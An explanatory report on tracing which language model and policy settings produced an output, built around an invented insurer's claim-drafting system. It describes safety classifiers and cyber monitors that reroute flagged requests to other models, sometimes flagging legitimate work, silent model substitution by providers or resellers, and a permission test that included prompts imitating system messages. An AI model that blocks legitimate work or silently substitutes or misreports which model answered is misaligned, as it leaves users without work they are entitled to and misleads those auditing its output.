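# Recording which AI model and policy settings produced an output, and limiting reliance on that output

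## What has to be known about an output before it is used

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, programs that generate text in reply to a written request. Customers usually have no copy of the model, so their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The request names the model the customer wants, and the text returned is the output.

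An output depends on the model and on the instructions and safety filters the provider adds to it. The provider can change these additions, and sometimes the model itself, without changing the model's name. An organisation therefore has several things to find out before it acts on an output, and they are easy to confuse because one fluent reply can make them all seem settled.

### An invented insurer

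Suppose an insurer has a language model draft decisions on household claims. A policyholder reports a burst pipe and sends photographs and a repair invoice for £4,200. The model drafts a decision to approve the claim and pay £4,200, and a payment program acts on the draft and sends the money. But the draft leaves out the policy's £500 excess, the part of each loss that the customer pays, so the insurer should have sent £3,700.

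Four separate questions apply to that draft:

- Which model wrote it?
- Under which rules did the model run?
- Is the draft correct?
- What may the insurer do with it?

Even if the insurer has complete records of which model produced the draft, when, and with which instructions and filters, the payment is still £500 too high. Somebody has to check the policy itself to find out whether it has an excess, because the records only cover how the draft was produced. An unknown model running under instructions that nobody kept could equally draft a correct decision.

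Records do help indirectly with correctness. If the insurer once ran a model on 2,000 old claims and counted the errors, that error rate is evidence about today's draft only if the same model wrote it under the same rules, which a good record can establish. The insurer can then use the rate to decide how much checking to pay for, but not to determine whether the burst-pipe draft itself contains errors.

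Reading the prose carefully doesn't help much either. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on who answers for the harm when language models err, that a database with no matching entry returns nothing, whereas a language model returns something even when it lacks the knowledge. The unsupported answer is written in the same register as a supported one. They accept that error rates fall from release to release, but cite two formal results that limit how far they can fall. The first is that a model calibrated to its training data must make up facts at a rate no lower than the share of facts that occur only once in that data. The second is that every computable language model will produce falsehoods on some inputs. These results are a reason not to wait for a release that needs no checking, though neither gives an error rate for insurance claims.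 The overlooked excess also isn't quite the case they describe, since the excess was in the file.

How the insurer may use the draft depends partly on the answers to the other questions and partly on the stakes. A draft may be good enough to show a claims handler but not to base a payment on. A simple use rule might let the payment program act alone below £1,000 and require a person's approval above that.

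### Names for the parts

A *model version* is one fixed set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. One product name may cover many versions over its life. An *alias* is a model name that the provider can point at a different version, and a *snapshot* is a name that the provider promises to keep on one version until it retires that version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in software that calls language models, cites `gpt-4o` as an alias and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` as a snapshot. It treats relying on an alias alone as a fault in itself, because the weights, prompts and safety filters behind the alias can change without notice.

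A model name's form doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated release, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same form, is a snapshot. The word "snapshot" is also used inconsistently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version so that behaviour stays consistent, but OpenAI's *Changelog* also applies the word to `chat-latest`. That name follows whatever model ChatGPT currently offers, and OpenAI updated it in June, August and October 2026, so it is an alias in the sense used above. If an insurer's file notes only that it "uses a snapshot", the model it uses could still change.

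The *requested model* is the one the caller asked for, and the *serving model* is the one that wrote the answer. They differ harmlessly when the requested name is an alias. OpenAI, for example, routes requests for `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-5.6-sol`. They can also differ because the provider sent the request to another model after the first one's safety filter declined it (a fallback), or because somebody along the way substituted a cheaper model. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard fields for logging what AI software does, has a separate field for each, with sample values of `gpt-4` for the requested model and `gpt-4-0613` for the model that generated the response.

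A *policy profile* is the full set of rules in force for one request: the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives along with the user's text), the filters and their thresholds, the customer's access tier, and the tools the model may use. The profile can change while the model version stays the same. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for a given model ID, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities, can change. Anthropic describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor.

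Some changes behind a stable model name are larger than that. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It kept the names and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. Had the insurer been using GPT-6 Sol, the same photograph of the wet ceiling could have led to different drafts on 24 and 26 September, even if the insurer had changed nothing. An exact model name and a full policy profile might not have captured the difference, because an encoding bug is hardly a "rule" and it is unclear from the changelog entry whether the weights changed. The time of the request would have shown whether a draft came before or after the fix.

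A diagram of the insurer's system would probably show the model and the settings applied around it as one rectangle, labelled with the model's name, between the claim file and the payment program. *Model box* is a description of that rectangle, not an established term. Drawing the model and settings as one component is convenient for planning, but it hides too much for tracing a bad payment because the label leaves out the settings.

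An *output record* is the stored entry that links one output to its serving model, policy profile, inputs and time. Some researchers already keep similar records. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025), a finance study that ran its tasks on several hosted models, saved the requested and returned model identifiers, response ID, creation time, number of retries, raw text and other fields for every request. The study also notes that its model names refer to specific hosted implementations, not to every deployment with the same family name. An insurer would also want the claim file as it stood on the day the output was produced, and whatever it can learn about the filters.

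Gaps in the record of an output's settings can be permanent. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of language models that simulate users, the stored results for a model called MiMo show its "thinking" mode switched on, but the program that collected them switches the mode off by default. Nobody saved the settings chosen at launch, so there is now no way to tell whether the mode was on for any single MiMo answer.

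### Hashes and signatures

Anyone with access to a stored record can edit it, so the record needs some protection against unnoticed changes. A *hash function* is a calculation that turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a digest of 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Barker's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, a US government standard that later editions have replaced, states that any change to a message will, with very high probability, produce a different digest. The SHA-256 digest of the single character "1" begins 6b86b273, and that of "2" begins d4735e3a. If the insurer stores the digest of its draft and someone later changes £4,200 to £14,200, a newly calculated digest will no longer match the stored one. The digest depends on the exact characters, so "4200" and "4200.0" also give different digests although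 the sum is the same, and programs have to agree on one way of writing the data before they hash it. Hash functions can also become outdated. NIST, the US standards institute, disallowed the older SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013. Because calculating a hash requires no secret, someone who can replace both the draft and its stored digest can make the two match.

A *digital signature* deals with that last problem. The signer has two linked keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it shares freely. A signing program combines the private key with the digest of the message, and a checking program then tests whether the message, signature and public key match. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, this gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) notes that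 a signature can also serve as evidence to a third party, since the signer cannot easily disown it later. If the provider signs the draft "approve, pay £4,200", an employee of the insurer who raises the sum to £14,200 can recompute the digest but cannot produce a matching signature without the provider's private key. The unaltered draft still passes the check, even though it contains the £500 mistake.

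*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a format in which a signed statement accompanies each API response. The signature ties a particular answer to a particular request, but Guan acknowledges that it does not prove that the answer is true, that the provider added no hidden prompt, or that a specific set of weights ran. If the signer is malicious, checking the signature confirms only that this signer signed the statement.

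### Who can see what

Four parties stand around the burst-pipe draft. The provider runs the model. A reseller or gateway passes requests along, a *gateway* being a server between an organisation's programs and the model providers that routes requests and applies rules. The insurer is the deploying organisation, and the policyholder is the final user. In this invented arrangement each has a different view:

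| Party | Sees directly | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The weights, filters and hidden instructions in use; the request as it arrived | What the gateway changed beforehand; what the insurer did with the draft |
| Gateway or reseller | The request before and after its own changes; the provider's reply and any model name in it | Which version ran, and under which filters |
| Insurer | Its claim file, its own instructions, the reply as delivered, the payment | Whether the gateway altered anything; which version ran, and under which filters |
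| Policyholder | The damage, the policy, the decision letter, the money | Nearly everything about how the decision came about, including whether a model drafted it |

The gateway's row matters because, according to Guan, a gateway may add default settings, rewrite prompts, insert policy instructions or redact outputs. Suppose the insurer's instructions end with "deduct the excess", and a gateway that shortens long requests drops that line. The instruction would then appear in the insurer's log but not in the provider's. Both logs would be accurate, but nobody could explain the £500 from either one alone.

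The insurer often receives little information about which model produced an output. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* sought version information from eight models, but only GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 returned a version string with the response. For the other six, the paper could record only the model name requested and the date of the request. Original access to six of the eight models later ended. The paper does not attribute differences between the old results and those from replacement services to changes in the models, because the serving arrangement had also changed. The provider's name can be uncertain too. Many hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models, so OpenTelemetry warns that a log names the provider only as far as the logging software can identify it, and that the actual provider may be different.

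The insurer probably could not notice a rare substitution from the drafts themselves. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for mathematical proofs of what a provider ran, assumes that a provider can save money in ways that, at low substitution rates, are "undetectable from the visible text alone".

This dependence makes it hard for the insurer's management to explain a failure. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology executive writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog of Columbia Law School, observes that a supplier can update a model or its safety controls while the customer sees only the downstream effect, and that the facts needed to explain a failure may sit in two organisations. A gateway between them adds a third. He argues that the vendor risk reviews companies already do are not enough, because they assume a buyer who controls when new releases go live and can reproduce failures in its own environment.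 A customer of a hosted model may be able to do neither. He proposes testing whether management can show what changed, who was affected and which controls worked or failed within one business day of a significant change or incident on the supplier's side. This is one practitioner's advice, and he gives no data on how many companies would pass. The insurer in the example clearly would not pass unless it had already arranged access to the gateway's and the provider's logs.

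The policyholder knows least about the model but may be best placed to spot the error, because the excess is printed on the first page of their policy. However, someone who has been paid £500 too much has little reason to report it, so the insurer will learn from complaints mainly about drafts that pay too little.

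## Which model answered the request

The insurer's software sends a model name with every claim, so the easiest log to keep is a list of those names. That log is wrong whenever a different model answers, which can happen for ordinary reasons. The provider may point the name to a newer version, redirect the name of a withdrawn model, choose the model itself, or send a dangerous-looking request to a weaker model. Whether the insurer can later tell which model answered depends mostly on what the reply contains and whether the insurer's software saves it.

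### Names that move

Within a few months, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that sells access to its models and also publishes their weights, changed which models several of its names referred to. In August 2026 DeepSeek (2026) released a new version of its V4 Pro model and told API customers that the model names stayed the same. Software that sent `deepseek-v4-pro` before and after the release therefore reached two different versions. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* documentation did list the exact versions in a table, which matched `deepseek-v4-pro` to DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 and `deepseek-v4-flash`, the name of a smaller model, to DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. A customer who saved that table every day could have worked out the version from the date of a request, though this would have been clumsy.

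On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) retired V4 Flash and announced that requests using the old name would temporarily go to a new model, V4.1 Flash. The redirect keeps customers' software running when it would otherwise have stopped with an error, but the software then uses a model the customer has not tested.

Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI hardware, lists V4 Flash at 284 billion parameters (weights) and V4.1 Flash at 552 billion, with a new architecture. DeepSeek reports that the score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 54.4 to 74.2, while the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, fell from 37.8 to 36.8. The insurer could not safely guess from these mixed results whether its error rate on claims had risen or fallen.

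DeepSeek also planned to redirect requests for V4 Pro. Its launch notice said that from 04:00 UTC on 14 September every request for `deepseek-v4-pro` would go to V4.1 Flash. In an email reposted by a user called lionkor (2026) in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, DeepSeek told customers that V4.1 Flash had surpassed V4 Pro "across all key metrics", but its published score for V4 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam was 42.7, nearly six points above V4.1 Flash. Customers had four days to run their own comparison. According to Yotta Labs, which quotes the company's documentation, DeepSeek cancelled the redirect before it took effect and kept V4 Pro on sale at the same price. Anyone reconstructing September's logs from the launch notice alone would attribute every `deepseek-v4-pro` request after the 14th to the wrong model.

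DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash again on 17 October, replacing it with Flash-1017 under the same name and at the same price. Its reported score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 36.8 to 42.6. Yotta Labs noted two days later that the old `deepseek-v4-flash` name still worked, so a program that had used that name since August had probably reached three different models by then.

A name can also refer to two versions on the same day. In August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product stayed on the earlier ones. OpenAI distinguished them as the "August" and "July" versions in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. For some cybersecurity models, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that what an alias leads to can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved for the customer,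 so two companies could send the same alias at the same time and reach different models.

### Models chosen by the service or the reseller

A ChatGPT user might not select a specific model. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n'utilise pas une seule IA* describes a menu, introduced in March 2026, that offered paying subscribers three options (Instant, Thinking and Pro) instead of a list of individual models. ChatGPT then picked the underlying model based on the complexity of the prompt and other factors, and could switch models when the user reached a usage limit. Subscribers could still select older models and turn off automatic switching in a settings menu, though TechRadar's writer doubts that most people ever open it. The article is a journalist's account and isn't backed by logs. If a claims handler pasted the burst-pipe file into ChatGPT, the accurate record would be the option selected and the time,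 with the model left blank.

A reseller may still offer a model that its maker has retired. DeepSeek's weights are public, so other companies can run its models, and Yotta Labs was still selling V4 Flash after DeepSeek had retired it.

A reseller can also compress the weights by storing each one with fewer bits, which saves memory but rounds the values. The published V4.1 Flash file takes about 510 GB with most weights at 8 bits. At 4 bits each, 552 billion weights would take about 276 GB, so a reseller could run the model on roughly half as many graphics processors and keep the same name on the price list. Low precision isn't in itself a sign of cheating, since DeepSeek published V4 Flash in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. But an insurer that tested the model at one precision and bought it at another would be relying on weights it hadn't tested. The model name would not reveal the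 difference, and detecting it from outside takes the statistical tests described in a later section.

An outage can also change which model answers a request. On 20 July 2026, errors at an upstream provider disrupted GPT-5.3-Codex in GitHub's coding assistant, and GitHub (2026) reported that it was automatically rerouting traffic to reduce the impact. This could mean that requests went to another server running the same model or to a different model, and a developer who got odd code that afternoon would want to know which.

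### Codex and the switch to GPT-5.2

In February 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex gained a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk policy. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, published on 5 February 2026, said that automated monitors would look for suspicious cyber activity and that developers doing security work might notice the effects. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that Codex sent flagged traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills.

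*Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, describes how a Codex subscriber used logs to check which model was responding. The subscriber had been using Codex since the morning of 12 February, and in the afternoon it became much slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logging. At 20:41 UTC the log captured the message that closes a response, and its `model` field read `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. The post also links to issue 11561 in Codex's public code repository. A later comment suggests that the model switching came back even after the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

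This is one person's log, and the captured line doesn't include a reason for the switch. It does fit OpenAI's description, and it shows where a user could have found the information. The reply included the name and dated version of the model that wrote it, correctly as far as anyone can tell, but no notice appeared on the screen. According to a statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company planned to add notices to all versions of Codex. When OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* was written, the newest test version of the command-line tool showed a message, and the other versions were to follow "in the next few days". Until then, developers using the editor extension got no notice and had to suspect a switch before they would look for one.

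OpenAI expected the monitors to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that they would sometimes flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. At first the monitors acted on whole accounts, though OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. If a developer tested a company's defences on Monday, GPT-5.2 might therefore have written an ordinary web form for them on Tuesday. Nothing in the request for the form would have suggested a change of model.

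OpenAI handles flagged traffic differently when customers call its models through the API. It may suspend access to its specialist models GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, and the customer's software then receives an error with the code `cyber_policy`. An error disrupts the customer's work more than a weaker answer would, but it is much easier to log correctly.

With GPT-5.6, Codex moved towards asking the user. A flagged request triggers an extra check that can delay the reply, and the user can wait or retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. OpenAI promises on its help page that Codex will not silently switch models "through this control". That promise covers the retry button and is hard to read as a guarantee about every kind of routing. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those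 on earlier models, and OpenAI offers the retry because the safeguards also get in the way of harmless users.

### Inside a fallback response from Claude Fable 5

Anthropic offers its version of safety rerouting through its API, but customers have to request it. Its Claude Fable 5 model runs with safety classifiers, separate programs that check requests and replies and can stop an answer. If the customer hasn't set up rerouting, a declined request returns a normal response whose `stop_reason` field reads "refusal". If the request includes a `fallbacks` setting, the API passes the declined request to another model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, describes the original arrangement, in which that model was always Claude Opus 4.8. Customers can now name up to three fallback models from a permitted list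 or let Anthropic choose based on the kind of risk the classifier reported. Anthropic doesn't publish which fallbacks it chooses for each model, so customers who let it choose can learn which model ran only from the response.

Suppose the insurer also covers businesses against hacking. It asks Fable 5 to summarise a claim whose file includes a sample of the attacker's code. A classifier flags the request as a cyber risk, and Opus 4.8 writes the summary instead. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what the response would contain.

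The `model` field would read `claude-opus-4-8`, the model that produced the returned message, but it wouldn't show why that name differs from the one in the request.

The `content` field, which holds the answer as a list of blocks, would begin with a `fallback` block. Its `from` entry gives the model that declined, and its `to` entry gives the model that took over. A `trigger` entry, which Anthropic added after the June launch, gives the category of the refusal if there is one. If the caller asked for an alias, `from` repeats that alias, whereas `to` always gives the exact ID.

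The `usage.iterations` field lists every attempt with its token counts. Tokens are the pieces of text by which providers bill. In Anthropic's example, the `message` entry records 535 input tokens and no output tokens for Fable 5, and the `fallback_message` entry records 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens for Opus 4.8. The totals at the top of the `usage` field cover only the attempt that produced the answer, so a log that saves only those totals has no record of Fable 5's attempt.

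Even a `fallback_message` entry doesn't prove that the fallback model answered. If every model in the chain declines, the last refusal also includes that entry, so Anthropic's sample code also checks that `stop_reason` isn't "refusal". If the fallback model is overloaded, the API doesn't try it and returns the first refusal. The insurer could therefore get a summary for one hacking claim and a refusal for a nearly identical one, depending on whether the fallback model was overloaded.

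The fallback block isn't always there either. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API records which model served it, along with a hash of the conversation so far rather than its text. For about an hour, it sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model. Anthropic calls this *sticky routing*, and it avoids paying for another attempt that a classifier would probably stop. The block marks the point where one model's output gives way to another's, so a sticky turn has no block because Fable 5 never ran. If the claims handler next asks only "Which policy year is this?", Opus 4.8 will probably answer, and the response will contain a single `fallback_message` entry and no block. Bricken and colleagues therefore advise developers to rely on `usage.iterations`, and warn that statistics grouped by requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. Sticky routing is best-effort,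 so the API may try Fable 5 again at any point in the conversation.

Streaming complicates this further because text arrives before the answer is complete. If a classifier stops Fable 5 before it has produced anything, the API holds back the opening event until the fallback attempt has started, and the reader sees only Opus 4.8's text. Anthropic's documents conflict on what the software receives. Bricken and colleagues call this retry invisible and say that the stream carries no fallback event. According to the main reference page, the opening event names the fallback model and a fallback block comes first. A June 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* already said the same. The reference page is probably the better guide, since Anthropic has kept updating it. Under either description, a program that reads `usage.iterations` at the end of the stream identifies the model correctly.

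If the classifier triggers partway through a streamed response, two models write the answer. The customer keeps the text Fable 5 has already produced, and the API inserts a fallback block and passes that text to Opus 4.8, which continues from there. The summary of the hacking claim might open with Fable 5's account of the attack and end with Opus 4.8's estimate of the loss, with no visible break between them. Software that records the model from the opening event would attribute the whole summary to Fable 5, because that event was sent before the switch. Without streaming, the API discards Fable 5's partial text, and Opus 4.8 answers without seeing it.

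| What happened | Fallback block | `usage.iterations` | Author of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier stopped Fable 5 before any output | First in the content | Both models | Opus 4.8 |
| A classifier stopped Fable 5 partway, streaming | Between the two parts | Both models | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 |
| A classifier stopped Fable 5 partway, not streaming | First in the content | Both models, with Fable 5's discarded output counted | Opus 4.8 |
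| Sticky routing sent a later turn straight to Opus 4.8 | None | Opus 4.8 only | Opus 4.8 |

All of this applies only to requests that include the setting. Bricken and colleagues point out that "retry" buttons and similar features often build their own requests and can leave the setting out. A handler might then type a question and get an answer from Opus 4.8, but get a refusal to the same question after pressing "retry" in the same application.

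### Whose score is it?

Buyers choose models by their test scores, so a score attached to the wrong model can mislead people long after the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, maintains an open-source testing program called Inspect. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect tracks Anthropic's substitutions.

For each response, Inspect stores the model that wrote it in `ModelOutput.model`. A second field, `ModelOutput.fallback`, records the requested model, the model that served the request, the number of requests that fell back, and Anthropic's list of attempts. Inspect also fills in this field for sticky turns, with an empty list of handovers. Its results viewer shows the total number of fallbacks for each test item, and the heading for an affected item reads `anthropic/claude-fable-5 (fallback → claude-opus-4-8)`. UK AISI still says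 that fallback responses omit the reason for a refusal, although Anthropic's current format includes it.

Without these fields, a tester can credit one model with another's results. Suppose a tester runs 100 hacking exercises on Fable 5. The classifiers stop 30 of them, and Opus 4.8 takes over and solves 12. Fable 5 solves 56 of the remaining 70. In a log organised by requested model, Fable 5 scores 68%, although Opus 4.8 solved 12 of the 68 exercises.

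With fallback turned off, each refusal typically scores zero, which UK AISI notes is indistinguishable from a genuine failure at the task, and the total drops to 56%. Inspect has an option to turn refusals into errors so that they aren't mistaken for wrong answers. Counting only the exercises that Fable 5 finished gives 80%, but this excludes the exercises the classifiers stopped, which may well have been the hardest or most realistic ones.

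Which figure is useful depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who plans to use Fable 5 with fallback turned on may care most about the 68%, provided the report describes it as the score of the pair. None of the three figures shows how dangerous Fable 5 would be without its classifiers.

It is harder to separate the models' work on longer tasks. An agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) may make dozens of model calls on one exercise, and after a single refusal Opus 4.8 can take over the remaining steps. Inspect's count for an exercise also includes fallbacks by any model that helped to grade it, so the tester may have to open the transcript to find out whether Opus 4.8 did the hacking or the grading.

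### Pinning a version

The usual remedy is to pin the model, which means requesting an exact version and staying on it until the customer decides to change. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has a draft control called *AI Model Version Pinning*. It requires a company to keep a register that fixes an explicit, unchangeable version of every model it uses in production, and to reapprove a model whenever the provider's version changes.

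Some providers don't let customers request a model by a dated name. OpenAI's page for GPT-5.3-Codex lists only one name, `gpt-5.3-codex`, which has no date. DeepSeek dated its versions in its documentation but told customers to send names without dates. An insurer using either model could record a version in its register but couldn't use a dated name in its requests.

A company can get around this by running a published model itself. DeepSeek released the weights of V4.1 Flash under a licence that permits this, and a downloaded copy doesn't change when the API does. But running it is expensive. Yotta Labs, which rents out the hardware and so has a commercial interest in the estimate, says the practical minimum is a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. The expense may be reasonable for a bank, but it is hard to justify for drafting letters about burst pipes.

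Pinning also controls only which model is requested. The Codex subscriber had selected GPT-5.3-Codex, but GPT-5.2 answered. To catch this, the insurer's software has to compare the model named in each reply with the versions the insurer has tested, and hold back drafts from any other model. If the insurer allows Fable 5 to fall back, it should explicitly name Opus 4.8 as the fallback and run its 2,000 old claims through that model as well. Otherwise, a classifier would send the claims that looked unusual to an untested model. The comparison catches only substitutions that the provider reports, because the provider supplies the name in the reply.

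## Which policy settings were in force

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is on general sale and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. If an insurer and a vetted laboratory ask the same question about a toxin, the model may answer the laboratory while a classifier blocks the insurer's request.

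The safeguards greatly affect test results. The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also used the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that pair, Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of writing software exploits. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests because its classifiers repeatedly routed the work to Opus 4.8.

The name "Mythos 5.1" doesn't show which safeguards were on. A laboratory in Anthropic's life sciences program gets relaxed biology safeguards, while access to the cyber capabilities comes through a separate program. For its own tests, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, so a published score may come from a configuration that the laboratory can't use. A company can also receive Mythos output without being vetted, because Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses, runs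 on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer.

### The parts of a policy profile

A useful profile covers every rule that could have changed the output. For the insurer, several parties control those rules:

| Part | Who controls it | What the insurer can record |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Insurer, though the provider may add its own instructions | Its own text in full |
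| Tools the model may use | Insurer | The full list |
| Request settings, such as permitted fallback models | Insurer, within the provider's limits | The values sent, and any warning that came back |
| Automatic model switching in Claude's apps | The person using the app | The switch position, if somebody notes it |
| Data masking, model access and spending rules | Whoever runs the gateway | A revision number, if the gateway supplies one |
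| Access tier | Provider | The tier and the date of approval |
| Safety classifiers and their thresholds | Provider | The date, the platform and any published notice |

A setting in the insurer's request may have no effect. UK AISI notes that its testing program gives a warning and ignores the list of fallback models when the request goes through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A log copied from the insurer's configuration file would then record fallback as on when it was off.

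Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Something in an attachment can therefore trigger a block when a claims handler asks a harmless question, so the record needs to include the attachment to explain the block.

### Giving the profile an identifier

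The insurer can store each profile once, compute a short identifier for it with the hash function described earlier, and put that identifier in the output record. This avoids copying a long system prompt into every record.

Suppose the insurer's profile has three parts, always in the same order, with each value written as plain digits or as "true" or "false". One part is a filter that the insurer runs itself. It scores each draft from 0 to 10 for the risk that it reveals another customer's details, and holds back any draft that scores at or above a threshold. The insurer calculates the SHA-256 digest of each value and keeps the first eight characters:

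| Part | Value | Start of digest |
|---|---|---|
| Edition of the system prompt | 5 | ef2d127d |
| Model may send payments | false | fcbcf165 |
| Filter threshold | 7 | 7902699b |

Joined, these give the identifier `ef2d127d-fcbcf165-7902699b`. If the insurer raises the threshold to 8, the identifier becomes `ef2d127d-fcbcf165-2c624232`. A draft that scores 7 would wait for a person under the first profile but not under the second, although the model and its instructions are the same.

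Hashing the whole profile at once would give a single digest, but it wouldn't show which part had changed. A real system should also hash the full text of the prompt instead of an edition number. Otherwise somebody could correct a sentence and forget to raise the number, and the identifier would stay the same. Hashing also doesn't keep a short setting secret, because anyone can hash the numbers from 0 to 10 and see that 7902699b stands for 7.

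The insurer can't do any of this for Anthropic's filters, because it doesn't have their rules or thresholds. The accurate entry is "unknown", with the time, the platform and whatever the provider had published by then. Putting an undated "unknown" inside the hashed profile would be misleading, because the digest would be the same in June and September even if the filters had changed. If the provider's part is kept outside the profile, two matching identifiers show only that the insurer's own settings matched.

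Asking the provider later may not help. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic stored that model's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flagged a policy violation. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic offers eligible customers of the newer model zero data retention until a new storage system is ready. That is better for the policyholder's privacy, but Anthropic would have no stored exchange to examine if the insurer queried a draft.

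### Rules that a gateway enforces

An organisation that runs its own gateway can keep a much better record of its own rules. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) built a gateway at PayPal using Envoy, an open-source program for relaying network traffic, and describe it in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*. By September 2026, more than 12,000 developers used it, and it handled millions of requests a day.

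An administrator writes a rule change, such as a higher spending cap for one business unit, and the management software checks that it is valid and doesn't conflict with other rules. A central administrator must then approve any cap that a business unit proposes, unless PayPal has allowed automatic approval for it. Nobody may approve their own change. The system can also tie the approval to the exact wording the reviewer saw, so that it detects any later edit. The software stores the change with an audit entry, then builds a *bundle*, a numbered package of the current rules, the data on who may use which model, and a copy of the organisation chart. Each running copy of the gateway checks regularly for a new bundle, loads it without restarting and applies it to every request.

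If a new bundle fails to load, the gateway keeps using the last good one. The management software therefore reports both the saved revision number and the one in force. If an administrator saved revision 42 at 14:00 and it failed to load, a draft written at 14:05 would run under revision 41, but an output record that took the saved number from the database would incorrectly show 42.

Even the correct revision number isn't enough to reconstruct a decision, because one revision can treat two people differently. PayPal tries out new rules on small groups, grants individual exemptions, and bases some permissions on who reports to whom. It also runs new rules in "shadow mode" first, where the gateway works out what a rule would have done but blocks nothing. The insurer would therefore also need to record the caller and whether the rule was being enforced.

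Some gateway rules change what the model reads. For certain uses, PayPal's gateway masks personal data before a request leaves the company. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that this can spoil the task, since a model can't apply an age rule to a masked date. In the burst-pipe case, masking the date of loss would prevent the model from checking whether the policy had started by then. An investigator reading the claim file would see the date and might blame the model for ignoring it.

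PayPal's own staff report that, in the company's benchmark, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request and at most 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests. The benchmark used a simulated model provider and covered only the core request path, so stricter rules could take longer.

### Reusing work done under other rules

Computer systems save time by reusing earlier results, but the rule that allowed a result may have changed since it was stored. Suppose the insurer's filter threshold is 8, so a draft scoring 7 passes and the software stores it for reuse. The next day the insurer lowers the threshold to 7. If a similar claim arrives and the software returns the stored draft without filtering it again, the draft gets through even though the new threshold should have blocked it. To prevent this, the software needs to store the profile identifier with each answer and refuse to reuse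 the answer under a different profile.

The same problem can occur inside a model. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, worked with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token. They froze an existing model, added private experts trained to use tools, and made access to them depend on a permission outside the prompt. The permission takes effect before the model chooses its experts. If it is missing or malformed, the request gets only the public experts. The policy therefore determines which weights run, so the name of the weight file isn't enough to identify what produced an answer, even if nobody has changed the file.

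A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already read in a key-value cache. A service can reuse that cache when another request begins with the same text. Suppose an authorised user sends a long insurance contract through the private experts, and an unauthorised user then sends a request that opens with the same contract. If the service matched caches by text alone, it would reuse the first user's cache, and the second answer would draw on results computed by the private experts even though none of them ran for that request. Huang and Singh attach a policy tag to each cache and reject reuse across policies before the model starts.

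Huang and Singh tested the arrangement in 64 scenarios, which included attempts to reuse caches, prompts that imitated system messages, and missing permissions. No private expert ran in any of the 96 events where the system should have denied access. They also tested a more common design, which puts a permission check in front of a small trained add-on called an adapter. When access was denied, parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times, about 0.04% as often as when access was allowed. These results strongly support a narrow claim. Huang and Singh assume that an attacker can't alter the server or the permission itself, and they don't claim that the public experts lack the restricted skill.

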